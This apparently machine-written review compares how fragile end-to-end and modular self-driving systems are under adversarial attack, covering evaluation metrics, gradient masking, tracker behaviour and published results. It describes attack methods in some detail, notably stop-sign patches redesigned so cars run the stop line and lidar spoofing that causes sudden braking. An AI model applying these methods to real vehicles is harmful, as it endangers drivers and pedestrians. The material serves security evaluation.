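# Are End-to-End Driving Policies More Adversarially Fragile than Modular Stacks?

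## Driving architectures, attacks and the meaning of fragile

Self-driving software turns readings from cameras, lidar (a laser scanner that measures distance), radar and satellite positioning into steering, throttle and brake commands. Engineers have usually split the job among separate programs for finding objects, predicting how they will move, planning a path and steering along it. A newer approach is to train a single neural network to go from the sensor readings to the path. An attacker can make a neural network's output badly wrong by making small, carefully computed changes to its input. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example. Both kinds of driving software now contain neural networks, so both have this weakness. The dispute is over whether combining these tasks in one network makes it worse.

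### Four architectures and one pedestrian

Suppose a car is passing a row of parked vans when a pedestrian steps out between two of them.

In a modular stack, the perception module detects the pedestrian in the camera image and lidar points and outputs an explicit object with a label, a position and a three-dimensional box. Tracking software links the box to boxes from earlier frames to estimate the pedestrian's speed. The prediction module extends the track a few seconds ahead, into the car's lane. The planning module receives only the box and the predicted track, not the image. It computes a path that brakes and passes it to a controller that operates the pedals. The stack logs each of these outputs, so if the car fails to brake, an engineer can check whether the box was missing, the predicted track went in the wrong direction, or the planner produced a bad path from a good prediction.

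*A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues, 2020) counts this traceability as a major advantage. Real stacks have far more parts than the sketch above. Stanley, the car that won a 2005 US government race for driverless vehicles, ran about thirty modules. The drawback of modularity is that later modules cannot recover anything the box leaves out, such as which way the pedestrian was looking and, often, the detector's uncertainty about whether there was a pedestrian at all. Modular stacks still dominate among deployed vehicles, according to *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2026).

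A direct policy has no such handovers to inspect. It takes in sensor data and outputs a path or a steering and braking command. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (Kapse, 2026) describes an early example, the 1989 system ALVINN, which passed a road image of 30 by 32 units and a coarse laser range image through 29 hidden units to get a turn direction. Modern networks are much larger, but in the pedestrian scene the only readable record is still an image and a path that slows down or doesn't. The numbers inside the network change when the pedestrian appears, but training didn't tie any particular number to "pedestrian", so an engineer has to run further experiments on the network to find the cause of a missed stop. Many of these networks also don't control the pedals directly. In the arrangement that *Beyond Planning* (2026) sets out to improve, the model produces a reference trajectory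 and a separate controller follows it.

A jointly trained planner keeps recognisable modules but trains them together. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Module-wise Adaptive Adversarial Training for End-to-end Autonomous Driving*, write such a system as a chain of functions, simplified here to f(x) = f₃(f₂(f₁(x))), where x is the sensor data, f₁ perception, f₂ prediction and f₃ planning. A modular stack would fit the same formula, but joint training adjusts all the functions to reduce one combined error. The two designs also differ in what passes between the functions. In UniAD, the 2023 system that most papers take as their example, the modules exchange "task queries", which are learned vectors of numbers (*End-To-End Planning of Autonomous Driving in Industry and Academia*, 2024).

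A jointly trained planner therefore represents the pedestrian both as a vector, which the planning module uses, and as a box or predicted path, which software can decode from the vector and display. A later model of this type, *UniLION* (2025), can display its detections, tracks, map, predicted occupancy (which patches of ground something will fill), predicted motion and plan, which is much more than a direct policy offers. But the planner works mostly from the vectors, so a correct box on the screen does not guarantee that the planned path took account of the pedestrian.

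A hybrid system follows a learned policy with a separate component that can change the policy's output. Interfuser, a complete driving program (an "agent") for the CARLA driving simulator, has a safety controller that constrains its driving actions (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026, *AD²*). If the network's path continues past the vans and the controller has a record of someone in the road, the controller brakes, and the log holds both the path and the override. Other checks are narrower. *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (Wong, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied two CARLA agents, NEAT and TCP, that compare the network's waypoints with the next satellite-navigation target and steer for the target if the two disagree too much. That rule can correct a car that is veering off its route, but it doesn't protect the pedestrian.

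Papers use "end-to-end" and "modular" inconsistently. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes "end-to-end" as overloaded, and its own definition covers any learned or differentiable system whose final training objective is a driving action or plan, which includes both ALVINN and UniAD. "Modular" is even more confusing. *Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zeng, He and colleagues, 2026) divides end-to-end systems into "monolithic" and "modular" ones, so the modular agents its attack degrades are end-to-end networks. *A Survey on Large Language Model-empowered Autonomous Driving* (2024) classifies UniAD as "modular end-to-end". *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) uses "hybrid" for networks that retain some modular elements, without implying a safety check. Someone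 who reads only abstracts could easily count a result as evidence for the wrong side. In this report, a modular stack is software whose parts engineers built separately and joined through defined outputs, UniAD and its relatives are jointly trained planners, and a hybrid system is a learned policy with a separate check on it.

### What an attacker can change, and what an attacker knows

An adversarial perturbation changes many pixels slightly. The usual limit is ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, where x is the clean image, x′ the altered one and ε the budget. Under the maximum norm with ε = 8 on the common 0-to-255 scale, no colour value changes by more than 8. One perturbation that Sahu and colleagues tested fills the scene with ghost objects. Changing the digital image this way normally requires access to the vehicle's software.

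A patch, by contrast, covers a small area, but the attacker can change that area as much as they like, print the result and put it on a road, a sign or a wall. Patches are often conspicuous, but Wong and colleagues point out that this hardly matters if nobody in the car is watching the road. Sensor interference corrupts the measurement itself. Sound can blur a camera's picture by disturbing its image stabiliser, and electromagnetic signals can add coloured strips to the picture.

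Researchers also sort attacks by what the attacker knows. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) defines a white-box attacker as one who knows everything about the model, including its trained parameters, which makes for a worst-case test. A grey-box attacker typically knows the kind of model but not its parameters, and trains a substitute to practise on. A black-box attacker has no substantial inside knowledge and learns by sending inputs and watching the outputs. Papers use these terms inconsistently too. The grey-box attacker of Zeng and colleagues can compute gradients through the target's Transformer backbone (the large network that turns images into features) but not through the part that chooses the path, while the black-box attacker of Sahu and colleagues may not even query the target.

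An attacker can have full access to a model without having access to the vehicle that runs it. *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues, 2024) grades access to the model and access to the vehicle separately. In most of the 21 studies it catalogues, the attacker has full knowledge of one network and almost none of the software around it. "White-box" can therefore describe different amounts of knowledge, since a detector is only one module of a modular stack, while a direct policy covers nearly everything between the camera and the path.

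Most attacks enter through the sensors, but attackers can also target later stages. Zhang and colleagues let their white-box attacker add noise to the features entering each module of a jointly trained planner. The taxonomy of Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues includes the modular counterpart, malware that corrupts the outputs of object detection, tracking and sensor fusion. An attacker could also alter the commands sent to the actuators, the motors that turn the wheels and apply the brakes. Such an attack bypasses perception and planning, so it reveals little about whether end-to-end or modular designs are more fragile.

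A successful attack on a network may still leave the car driving normally. Wong and colleagues designed patches to stop three CARLA agents, and all three stopped. Their steering patches changed the direction that the TCP and NEAT networks predicted, but the cars kept to their routes because downstream navigation rules and controllers overrode the prediction. With TCP's rules switched off, the steering attack pushed the car out of its lane. A measure of fragility based on wrong network outputs would have given both versions of TCP the same score.

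### Measuring fragility

So the measure has to count drives. Let b be the attack budget, for example the pixel change, the patch area or the share of frames affected. Let S(b) be the share of test runs in which the car completes its route without a collision, a lane departure, a wrongful stop or a broken traffic rule, under the strongest attack that testers can find within budget b. S(0) is the same share with no attack. Then:

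absolute fragility = S(0) − S(b)

relative fragility = (S(0) − S(b)) / S(0)

The car has to actually drive, at least in simulation, because in an open-loop test on recorded data its mistakes never change what happens next. S(b) is also only as reliable as the search for attacks. If the search stalls, for instance because of gradient masking, the system looks more robust than it is.

The definition follows older practice in machine-learning security. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) notes that researchers often equate a classifier's security with how much performance it loses under a simulated attack. Biggio and Roli plot performance against attack strength. In their example of two hypothetical classifiers, the one that is more accurate on clean data performs worse under attack.

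Absolute and relative fragility can disagree. Take two invented systems:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Safe runs with no attack, S(0) | 95% | 60% |
| Safe runs under attack, S(b) | 60% | 35% |
| Absolute fragility | 35 points | 25 points |
| Relative fragility | 37% | 42% |

A loses more percentage points, but B loses a larger share of its original success rate. Counting failures instead of successes makes A look much worse, because its unsafe runs rise eightfold, from 5% to 40%, while B's rise from 40% to 65%. Yet A is still the safer car under attack, with 60% of its runs safe against B's 35%, which is presumably what a passenger would want to know. All of these figures are correct, but reporting only one of them largely determines which car looks better, so a study needs to report both S(0) and S(b).

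Sahu and colleagues tested Interfuser and Transfuser, an agent without Interfuser's safety controller, on a 1,130-metre simulated route. They gave each a driving score out of 100, which multiplies the share of the route completed by penalties for infractions. When they blurred the camera images on every eleventh frame, about twice a second, Transfuser's score fell from 100 to 36, while Interfuser's fell only from 74 to 70. By either formula, Transfuser is far more fragile at that budget. When they blurred every frame, both scores fell below 2, leaving almost no difference between them.

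They credit Interfuser's safety controller for its smaller losses. The same caution explains its poor clean score, because it stopped unnecessarily so often that it ran out of time. But under electromagnetic interference Interfuser scored 100 in three of nine settings, better than with no attack, which would make its fragility negative. Transfuser, attacked on every fourth frame, scored 13 under the mildest interference and 100 under the most severe. If S(b) reflected the strongest attack within the budget, it could never rise as the budget grew, since the attacker could always use the milder attack. One route is too few to estimate S(b) reliably.

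### The two hypotheses

The question is whether an end-to-end policy loses more safe driving than a modular stack at the same attack budget, when attackers optimise against the whole system and the two drive equally well without an attack. The last condition matters because absolute and relative fragility always give the same ranking when S(0) is equal. Counting published attacks won't answer the question, because the counts mostly reflect what researchers chose to attack. Of the 21 studies that Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues catalogue, 13 attacked perception modules and seven attacked end-to-end models.

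End-to-end policies are arguably more fragile because they give an attacker a more direct route to the steering and a defender fewer places to block it. Training a network from pixels to path requires derivatives that run all the way from the path back to the pixels, and an attacker who has the weights can use them to work out which pixels to change. In a modular stack, that chain of derivatives usually breaks where software turns features into a list of boxes or applies a rule. The attacker then has to target an intermediate step, such as making the detector miss an object, and the error often doesn't affect the driving. A false object, for example, has to last long enough for the tracker to accept it, and lie in the car's way, before the planner responds. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues cite work in which attacks fooled a detector but did not make the vehicle fail. The parts of an end-to-end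 policy instead exchange feature vectors, which can carry a disturbance in any direction, and Sahu and colleagues warn of nonlinear effects on the driving as a result. These vectors are also hard to check, because while a simple rule can reject a pedestrian who moves ten metres between two frames, there is no comparably simple rule for whether several hundred learned numbers are physically possible.

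The case that modular stacks are at least as fragile rests on the narrow interface between detector and planner. If the detector misses a pedestrian, the planner receives an empty road and cannot recover the pedestrian, even if the image contained other signs of a person. Kapse gives the example of a misclassified traffic light that leads to a wrong path and then to a collision. The stack's log would show afterwards which module had failed, but that would not prevent the collision. The attacker needs derivatives only through the detector, not the planner, and can download the detector's weights if it is a public model. An end-to-end policy can use more of the evidence in the image. In the dark, as Tampuu and colleagues note, a hidden car may be revealed by its headlights reflecting off other objects. A network can learn to use this cue, which a list of boxes cannot carry, and an attacker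 would have to suppress all such cues at once. Training on the driving task may help too. A detector trained to find every object gives a distant parked car the same weight as the pedestrian ahead, whereas a policy trained on the path can learn to respond mainly to what changes the path, so many perturbations that ruin the detections would not affect the driving.

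## What a fair comparison must control

Suppose a paper reports that a camera attack lowered an end-to-end policy's driving safety score by 40 points and a modular stack's by only 10. The gap could come from the architectures, but it could also come from an attack method that works well on only one of them, or from a lidar unit that only one of the cars had.

### How hard the attacker tried

Most attacks on neural networks follow a gradient. The attacker chooses a loss L, a number that rises as the system's output gets worse, and computes how L changes with each pixel. Then they nudge every pixel in the direction that raises L, trim the result so that it stays within the budget, and repeat, often hundreds of times:

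xᵢ₊₁ = Proj(xᵢ + α · sign(∇L(xᵢ)))

Here xᵢ is the image after i steps, α is the step size, ∇L is the list of derivatives, and Proj does the trimming.

These derivatives exist all the way through an end-to-end policy, but in a modular stack they are often zero. A detector proposes many candidate boxes, each with a confidence score s, and a filter keeps the boxes that score above a threshold, say 0.5. The filter is h(s) = 1 when s > 0.5 and h(s) = 0 otherwise. Its slope is zero everywhere except at the threshold, where it is undefined. The chain rule multiplies slopes together, so that zero removes any information about how to make a box disappear. An attack that cuts the pedestrian's score from 0.9 to 0.55 has almost hidden the pedestrian, but the plan hasn't changed and the gradient doesn't reflect the progress. The step that matches boxes to existing tracks and the planner's if-then rules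 cause the same problem.

This is gradient masking, where the search fails for lack of useful gradients even though a damaging image may exist well within the budget. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from one machine-learning conference that were said to withstand attackers with full knowledge of the model. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the paper's attacks broke six of those completely and the seventh partly. Where a step had no usable derivative, the attacks ran the system normally in the forward direction and used a smooth approximation only to compute derivatives. For the box filter, that would mean replacing the step function with an S-shaped curve in that derivative computation. This method cut the accuracy of one defence, PixelDefend, from a reported 46% under attack to 9% at the same budget.

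All nine defences protected image classifiers. Box filters block derivatives for the same mathematical reason as those defences, so the lesson probably carries over to driving, though this is an inference. A tracker also uses earlier frames, which creates a difficulty for the attacker that a smooth approximation alone doesn't solve.

The remedy is an adaptive attack, which the attacker designs after the system is final, knowing how it works. Attacks labelled adaptive can still be too weak. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented all thirteen published defences they tested, though the developers of nearly all of them had already tried adaptive attacks. Developers had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without rethinking it for the new one. For driving, the most important advice is to attack the whole system,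 to search by trial queries where gradients fail, and to check that a higher loss really means a more successful attack. Lowering the detector's total confidence fails this last check because an attacker can make great progress on it by hiding parked cars across the street from the detector, while the pedestrian ahead is still clearly detected.

End-to-end policies can also look more robust than they are when the attack is weak. *Off the Rails* (2026) describes attacks on four planners that score candidate paths and choose among them. One planner, GTRS-Dense, lost at most 3.3% of its score to a patch that had to work across many recorded drives. The paper attributes this small loss to the limits of the patch attack, and the same planner did much worse when the attacker could alter the digital image.

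Athalye and colleagues list several signs that an attack is failing: random guessing finds bad inputs that the gradient search missed, an attacker without inside knowledge of the model beats one who has it, a larger perturbation budget does no more damage, or the attack fails even with no limit on the perturbation. The last sign is easy to check in driving. An attacker with no limit could replace the camera image with a picture of an empty road, so if a camera-only car still brakes for a pedestrian, something is wrong with the attack.

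Athalye and colleagues argue that a system that takes ten seconds to break is no more robust than one that takes one second. This is true under the definition of S(b), which assumes the strongest attack within the budget. But Tramèr and colleagues conclude that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because each defence needs its own careful work. If a stack takes a specialist a month to attack, someone who can only run a downloaded script can't attack it, and a car maker should care about that. This protection may not last, though, since the specialist can publish the attack for others to use. It therefore makes sense to report effort separately, for example by plotting the share of runs that remain safe after 100, 1,000 and 10,000 attempts to improve the attack. If the modular stack has more safe runs at first but the curves for the two architectures eventually meet, it was harder to attack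 but not less fragile. A gap that remains after both curves have flattened is better evidence of a difference in fragility.

### What the score measures

Attack papers on modular stacks often count detector errors, while papers on end-to-end policies often report how far the planned path moved. Nobody can convert missed boxes into metres of path error, and missed boxes don't reliably lead to bad driving. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) tested stop-sign attacks that had component-level success rates of up to 71% but caused no violations. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues read 50 attack papers in full for their taxonomy and kept only 21. The papers they dropped included some that ran an attack only on a dataset and some that never reported what the vehicle did.

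The usual open-loop measure for end-to-end planners is path error, the average distance between the planned path and the one the human driver took over the next three seconds. Researchers mostly compute it on nuScenes, a public set of recorded drives. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, found that a planner can do well on it while hardly using its cameras. "Ego status" is the car's own motion data, such as its speed and acceleration. They took a version of VAD whose planning module receives this data, and disturbed either the images or the speed reading:

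| Input to VAD | Path error | Planned paths that collide | Detection score (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 45.5 |
| All camera images blank | 0.46 m | 0.54% | 0 |
| Speed reading halved | 3.19 m | 1.71% | 45.5 |
| Speed reading set to zero | 6.16 m | 7.98% | 45.5 |

When VAD was given blank images, it detected nothing, but its path error rose by only 9 centimetres. This is mainly because about 74% of the nuScenes data is driving straight ahead, where carrying on as before is nearly always right. A small network with no camera input, given only the car's motion data and a command such as "turn left", had an average path error of 0.35 metres, slightly better than VAD's.

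If a camera attack raises VAD's path error by a tenth of a metre, this could mean that its vision is robust, or that its vision failed and the planner continued at the car's measured speed. A large rise is more informative. A crafted image can do more harm than a blank one, for instance by showing a lane that bends the wrong way. Path error would probably make a modular stack look more robust than it is too, because a detector that misses everything gives the planner an empty road and the planner drives straight on. The version of a planner that a paper attacked also matters. VAD's path error without an attack is 0.72 metres when the planning module gets no motion data, and 1.25 metres when no part of the model does. The official UniAD uses motion data only when it merges the camera images into a top-down view.

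Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) reached a similar result in *CADET* with a different approach. They looked for objects that influenced the planner SparseDrive but could not physically affect the car, such as those well off the road. Removing these objects from the planner's input changed the open-loop measures by less than 0.1 metres, so path error is a poor measure of what a planner depends on.

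Newer models show the same pattern. Alpamayo-1.5 writes out its reasoning before it plans a path. *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (Cercola, Luo et al., 2026) found that removing its speed history shifted the forward part of its plan roughly ten times as much as blanking its cameras, although steering depended more on vision. On ordinary recorded drives this did little visible harm. In closed-loop simulation with a stationary vehicle in the lane 40 metres ahead, the share of runs with a frontal collision rose from about one in four to about four in five, without any attack. A policy like this could pass many camera attacks unharmed because it relies too little on its cameras, so the test routes need hazards that a car can avoid only by seeing them. *Speed in the Blind Spot* (2026) found that general-purpose vision-language models also rely on the speed given to them, and that false speeds pushed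 their scores below random guessing.

Closed-loop tests can also measure this reliance. In *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status*, Tang, Feng and colleagues (2025) set the speed input to zero on Bench2Drive, a set of simulated routes in CARLA. VAD's driving score fell from 44 to 15. The score of their own redesign, which keeps motion data out of one of its two planning branches, fell from 49 to 20. Both lost about 30 points, which was 67% of VAD's score and 60% of the redesign's, so the redesign appears less fragile only if the loss is measured as a percentage of the original score.

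Even without an attack, path error is a poor predictor of how well a planner drives. In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026), Wang, Jiang and colleagues compared seven planners and found a rank correlation of −0.36 between path error and closed-loop driving score. A correlation of −1 would mean that planners with lower path error always scored higher, and with only seven planners, −0.36 could easily be chance. UniAD had the lowest path error but the second-worst driving score. On another benchmark, *DriveE2E* (2025), VAD had the lowest path error but UniAD drove best. According to Guan and colleagues, this is partly because open-loop measures often penalise a reasonable path merely for differing from the one the human driver chose.

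NAVSIM, another benchmark built on recorded drives, replaces path error with checks for collisions, leaving the road and lack of progress. Its score matched closed-loop rankings much better than path error did, with a correlation of 0.90 across eight planners. That makes it useful for screening attacks with little compute. But the correlation was measured on driving without attacks, and each NAVSIM test covers only four seconds, during which the other cars follow their recorded paths whatever the planner does. An attack that pulls the car slightly to the left in every frame could look harmless in that test and still put the car in the opposite lane after ten seconds.

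### Everything else that differs

A closed-loop test with a strong attacker can still measure the wrong thing, because two driving systems rarely differ only in architecture.

Sensors are probably the most obvious factor to control. Sahu and colleagues disturbed only the cameras and left lidar, radar and satellite positioning intact. That is a sensible way to study cameras, but if a modular stack had lidar and its end-to-end rival did not, the difference in their results under the same attack would mostly reflect the value of lidar. The eight planners in the NAVSIM comparison used three different image-processing backbones and also differed in sensors and training data. Any of these differences could change how a system responds to an attack.

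How well a system drives without an attack limits how much an attack can lower its score. On Bench2Drive, UniAD completed 16% of routes without an infraction, while SparseDriveV2 completed 70%. No attack can lower UniAD's score on that measure by more than 16 points. A paper that reported only UniAD's absolute drop would make jointly trained planners in general look robust.

PDM-Lite, a rule-based driver for the CARLA simulator, is a poor stand-in for a modular stack in this comparison. It doesn't use cameras, so it would appear perfectly robust to any camera attack. Instead, it reads the positions of other road users directly from the simulator, which researchers call privileged information. *End-to-end Conditional Diffusion for Realistic and Controllable Visual Traffic Scenario Generation* (2026) attributes PDM-Lite's top score, ahead of UniAD and VAD, to this privileged rule-based design.

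A fair comparison must also control the software that runs after the planner. A smooth controller may absorb a jerk in the planned path that a more responsive one would follow. UniAD also has an optional step that adjusts its path to avoid other road users. Li and colleagues found that this step cut the share of paths hitting other road users from 0.62% to 0.51% but raised the share hitting the kerb from 1.7% to 7.8%. Two studies of attacks on UniAD could therefore reach different results only because one used this step and the other didn't.

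Finally, some score differences come from random variation or scoring rules. The same model's Bench2Drive score varies by about 5 points between runs. Changing only the rules for slow driving and time limits raised the Hydra-NeXt planner's score from 66 to 74. A gap of a few points between two architectures under attack therefore means little unless the testers repeated the runs and scored both systems by the same rules.

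### A checklist

The right-hand column applies the checklist to the closed-loop test by Sahu and colleagues.

| Question for any paper | Answer for Sahu and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Is one of the systems really a modular stack? | No. Transfuser is an end-to-end policy and Interfuser a hybrid system. |
| Did the attacker optimise against each whole system, including its rules and checks? | No. The attacker could not query either agent. |
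| Does a bigger budget do more damage? | Not always. Transfuser sometimes did better under severe interference than under mild. |
| Does the score count whole drives? | Yes, in CARLA. |
| Does the car need its cameras on these routes? | Yes. Blurring every frame ruined both agents' scores. |
| Did the testers match sensors, backbone and training data? | Not the training. Each agent came ready-trained from its own developers. |
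| Do the systems drive equally well without an attack? | No. Transfuser scored higher. |
| Does either system read the simulator's own data? | No. Both drive from sensor readings. |
| Do they share a controller and safety checks? | No. Only Interfuser has the safety controller. |
| Is the gap larger than the variation between runs and routes? | Unclear, with one route. |

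## How an attack passes through a modular stack

An attack on a modular stack usually starts with one wrong output, such as a missing pedestrian or a lane line that bends the wrong way. Whether the car then does anything dangerous depends on the programs that receive that output, which can suppress the error or amplify it on its way to the brakes and steering.

### The detector's cut-off

In the earlier example of the pedestrian between the parked vans, the confidence score is 0.9 and the detector's cut-off is 0.5. If an attack lowers the score to 0.6, the car still brakes as usual. A further drop of 0.11, to 0.49, makes the detector discard the box, so the planner receives nothing about the pedestrian.

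If the score is roughly a probability, 0.49 means about an even chance that someone is in the road, and a human driver that unsure would slow down. A planner that receives only boxes can't, because it gets no box whether the score was 0.49 or 0.01. Some planners also receive the detector's uncertainty and allow for it. The cut-off works the same way for false objects. Raising a shadow's score from 0.3 to 0.45 has no effect, but raising it to 0.51 gives the planner an obstacle as definite as any other.

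The detector applies no such cut-off to a box's position. If an attack moves the box half a metre to the left without changing its score, the detector passes on the full half-metre error.

### What trackers filter out

The boxes go to the tracker. Most trackers use a Kalman filter, which predicts where each object should be in the next frame from its past position and speed, then corrects the prediction with the new box. The tracker accepts a new object only after it has appeared in H consecutive frames, and drops an old one only after R consecutive frames without a matching box. Engineers added these rules to handle detectors' ordinary mistakes, but the rules also limit the effect of brief attacks. If H is 6, a false object that lasts two frames never reaches the planner. If R is 60 and a pedestrian's box vanishes for ten frames, the tracker keeps the pedestrian and predicts their position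 from the last estimated speed.

Jia, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough*, pointed out that attacks on detectors had ignored this step. Following earlier recommendations, they set R = 60 and H = 6, which at 30 frames a second are 2 seconds and 0.2 seconds of video. With these values, an attack that only erases boxes has to succeed for 60 frames in a row. They concluded that it needs a success rate above 98%, which no published attack had reached.

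That 98% is 59 divided by 60, not the miss rate needed to make 60 misses in a row likely. If frames were independent, each with miss rate p, the chance of 60 misses in a row would be p⁶⁰, which is 0.2% at a miss rate of 90% and 30% at 98%. For a 50% chance, the miss rate would have to be about 98.9%.

The settings matter just as much. Jia and colleagues note that real deployments use smaller values of R and H. Wang and colleagues' stop-sign study used settings from two open-source driving stacks, Apollo and Autoware, and a research setting of R = 40. For each value of R, the table applies the same calculation to one given run of R frames.

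| Tracker setting | R | Chance of R misses in a row at a 90% miss rate | At a 98% miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoware | 5 | 59% | 90% |
| Apollo | 6 | 53% | 89% |
| Research setting in Wang and colleagues | 40 | 1.5% | 45% |
| Research setting in Jia and colleagues | 60 | 0.2% | 30% |

With Apollo's setting, a tracker offers little protection against a patch that works nine times in ten.

But frames are not independent. Consecutive frames show the patch at nearly the same distance and angle, in the same light, and the same network processes them. A patch that works in one frame will probably work in the next, so misses come in long runs, and 60 in a row is much more likely than p⁶⁰. Where these runs fall on the approach also matters. Wang and colleagues filmed a patched stop sign that the detector YOLOv5 missed in every frame beyond 35 metres, in about half the frames between 25 and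 30 metres, and in almost none between 15 and 20 metres. The average miss rate over the whole approach was 41%, but that average is a very poor guide to whether the tracker will lose the sign in time to matter.

Jia and colleagues also found that a short attack can get past the tracker by moving an object's box. The attacker erases the real box and makes the detector output a similar one slightly to the side. If the shift is small enough, the tracker matches the false box to the existing track and estimates that the object is moving sideways. When the attack stops, the real box no longer lines up with the track. The tracker treats it as a new object and waits H frames before accepting it, while the false track continues for up to R frames. On 20 hand-picked clips of recorded driving, attacking three frames in a row this way almost always worked. Attacks that only erased the box succeeded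 at most about 25% of the time with that few frames.

A large R therefore protects against erased boxes but keeps a false track for longer. With R = 60, if a parked car's track drifts into the lane, it stays there for two seconds, long enough to cause hard braking. The opposite attack, which moves the track of the car ahead out of the lane, is less alarming because with H = 6 the car is missing for a fifth of a second, in which time a vehicle at 50 km/h travels less than three metres. The experiment used recorded clips, so it couldn't test whether a car would brake or crash.

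### Stop signs missed at the wrong distance

Wang and colleagues tested a complete driving stack in a simulator, with a camera detector, a Kalman-filter tracker, Apollo's lane-following planner and standard controllers for speed and steering. They used three published stop-sign attacks, RP₂, SIB and FTE, against four detectors in five combinations. To measure how often each detector missed the sign in each of nine distance bands, they printed the patched signs at full size and filmed them on a real road from 45 metres down to 4 metres. In the simulator, they then randomly removed the sign's detection box at the measured rates.

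The car stopped in every run, at 25, 30 and 35 mph, because the detector rarely missed the sign at the distances that mattered for braking. At 30 mph, the car needs about 15 metres to stop. Under the SIB attack, YOLOv3 still detected the sign in 90% of frames between 15 and 20 metres, so the tracker was already tracking the sign before the car had to brake.

The best component-level result, 71% for RP₂ against YOLOv2, is also weaker than it sounds because it averages all nine distance bands, including five beyond 20 metres where YOLOv2 detected neither the clean sign nor the patched one. Between 10 and 15 metres, YOLOv2 detected the patched sign slightly more often than the clean one.

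Wang and colleagues then redesigned the attacks to account for the rest of the stack, changing how the attacker optimises the patch in two ways. First, they weighted each sign size in the training images by how often it would appear as the car approaches, whereas earlier attacks had weighted all sizes equally. A sign of width L at distance D appears s = fL/D wide in the image, where f is the camera's focal length. At constant speed, the number of frames in which the sign is roughly size s is proportional to 1/s², so the sign appears small for much longer than it appears large. Second, they optimised the patch only for distances between the farthest point at which the detector can recognise the sign and the last point at which the car can still stop.

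| Attack and detector | Speed | Runs past the stop line, original attack | Redesigned attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP₂, YOLOv2 | 25 mph | 0% | 100% |
| FTE, YOLOv3 | 25 mph | 0% | 40% |
| FTE, YOLOv3 | 30 mph | 0% | 100% |
| FTE, YOLOv5 | 25 mph | 0% | 10% |
| FTE, YOLOv5 | 30 mph | 0% | 80% |
| FTE, YOLOv5 | 35 mph | 0% | 100% |

With both changes, the average violation rate rose from zero to about 70%. Changing only the sizes raised it to 20%, and changing only the distances raised it to 28%. These results exclude speeds at which the car sometimes ran the clean sign, and the 10% result needed an extra adjustment to the patch. The detectors' average miss rate rose only from 55% to 74%, so a moderate improvement in the component-level attack was enough to take the car from never running the sign to usually running it. This is the same effect as in the cut-off example, but over whole drives.

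The original result of zero violations also depended on the setup. When Wang and colleagues varied the tracker settings and how hard the car brakes, the original FTE attack on YOLOv5 caused violations in 18% of runs at 35 mph, all of them with gentle braking. This makes sense because a car that brakes at 3.4 m/s² needs about 36 metres to stop from that speed, and the patch works well at that distance. The redesigned attack succeeded in about 98% of runs under the same variations. For pedestrians, an existing attack that uses a patterned T-shirt led to collisions in 47% of runs on average, and the redesigned version in 82%.

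The stack relied on the camera alone, which made it easier to attack. But dropping boxes independently within each distance band probably understates the danger, since real misses occur in consecutive frames. The study is weak evidence that modular stacks are safe, because the same stack failed once the attacker accounted for its braking distance.

### From a false track to a false collision

Any error in a track also goes into the prediction module's forecast. *SoK* (Zhang, Luo et al., 2025), a survey of 121 papers on sensor attacks and defences, gives the example of a false vehicle that an attacker creates by firing laser pulses at the lidar. To cause hard braking directly, the false vehicle has to appear very close to the car, but creating one within five metres is difficult against modern lidars. A false vehicle at medium range can have the same effect if it moves steadily towards the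 car's lane, because the prediction module extends its path across the car's. The false vehicle has to persist over many frames, and the software that merges the sensors has to give the lidar more weight than the camera. If the camera outweighs the lidar, the error does not reach the prediction module.

*A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes an attack that doesn't need lasers. Ordinary objects placed at chosen positions distort the lidar detections of a parked car. The prediction module then outputs a path for the car as if it were moving, and the planner brakes suddenly to avoid a collision that would not have happened. *Adversarial Perspectives on Security in AI-Driven Autonomous Driving* (2025), a doctoral thesis that covers an attack of this kind, attributes the problem to prediction and planning modules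 that accept perception outputs without checking them. It also describes attacks on the software that maps the road ahead. This software tends to predict symmetrical layouts even at forks and merges, and an attacker can exploit this with a roadside patch or light to cause an unsafe plan.

An attacker with access to the vehicle's software could skip perception. *Hacking Predictors Means Hacking Cars* (2024) perturbed the image input of the prediction model Trajectron++ in one recorded scene. The predicted positions of a nearby car bunched together, and the planner planned an abrupt stop. As with the parked car, the result is unnecessary braking, which is dangerous mainly because of the risk of being hit from behind.

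Perception errors that look harmless can also cause a crash. In *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors*, Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues (2023) edited the list of detected cars rather than the sensor data, searching for the smallest errors that would make a planner crash. They used two planners in five simulated situations, and first tuned the stack until 100 random samples of a real detector's typical errors caused no collisions in any of them. The search still found a crash in all five. In a left turn across oncoming traffic, the crash resulted from one missed detection out of 390, position errors averaging 6 centimetres, and small errors in the direction the cars were facing. Most of the error sequences scored above the 99th percentile of the detector's results on real recordings, so they would have counted as excellent on a standard perception test.

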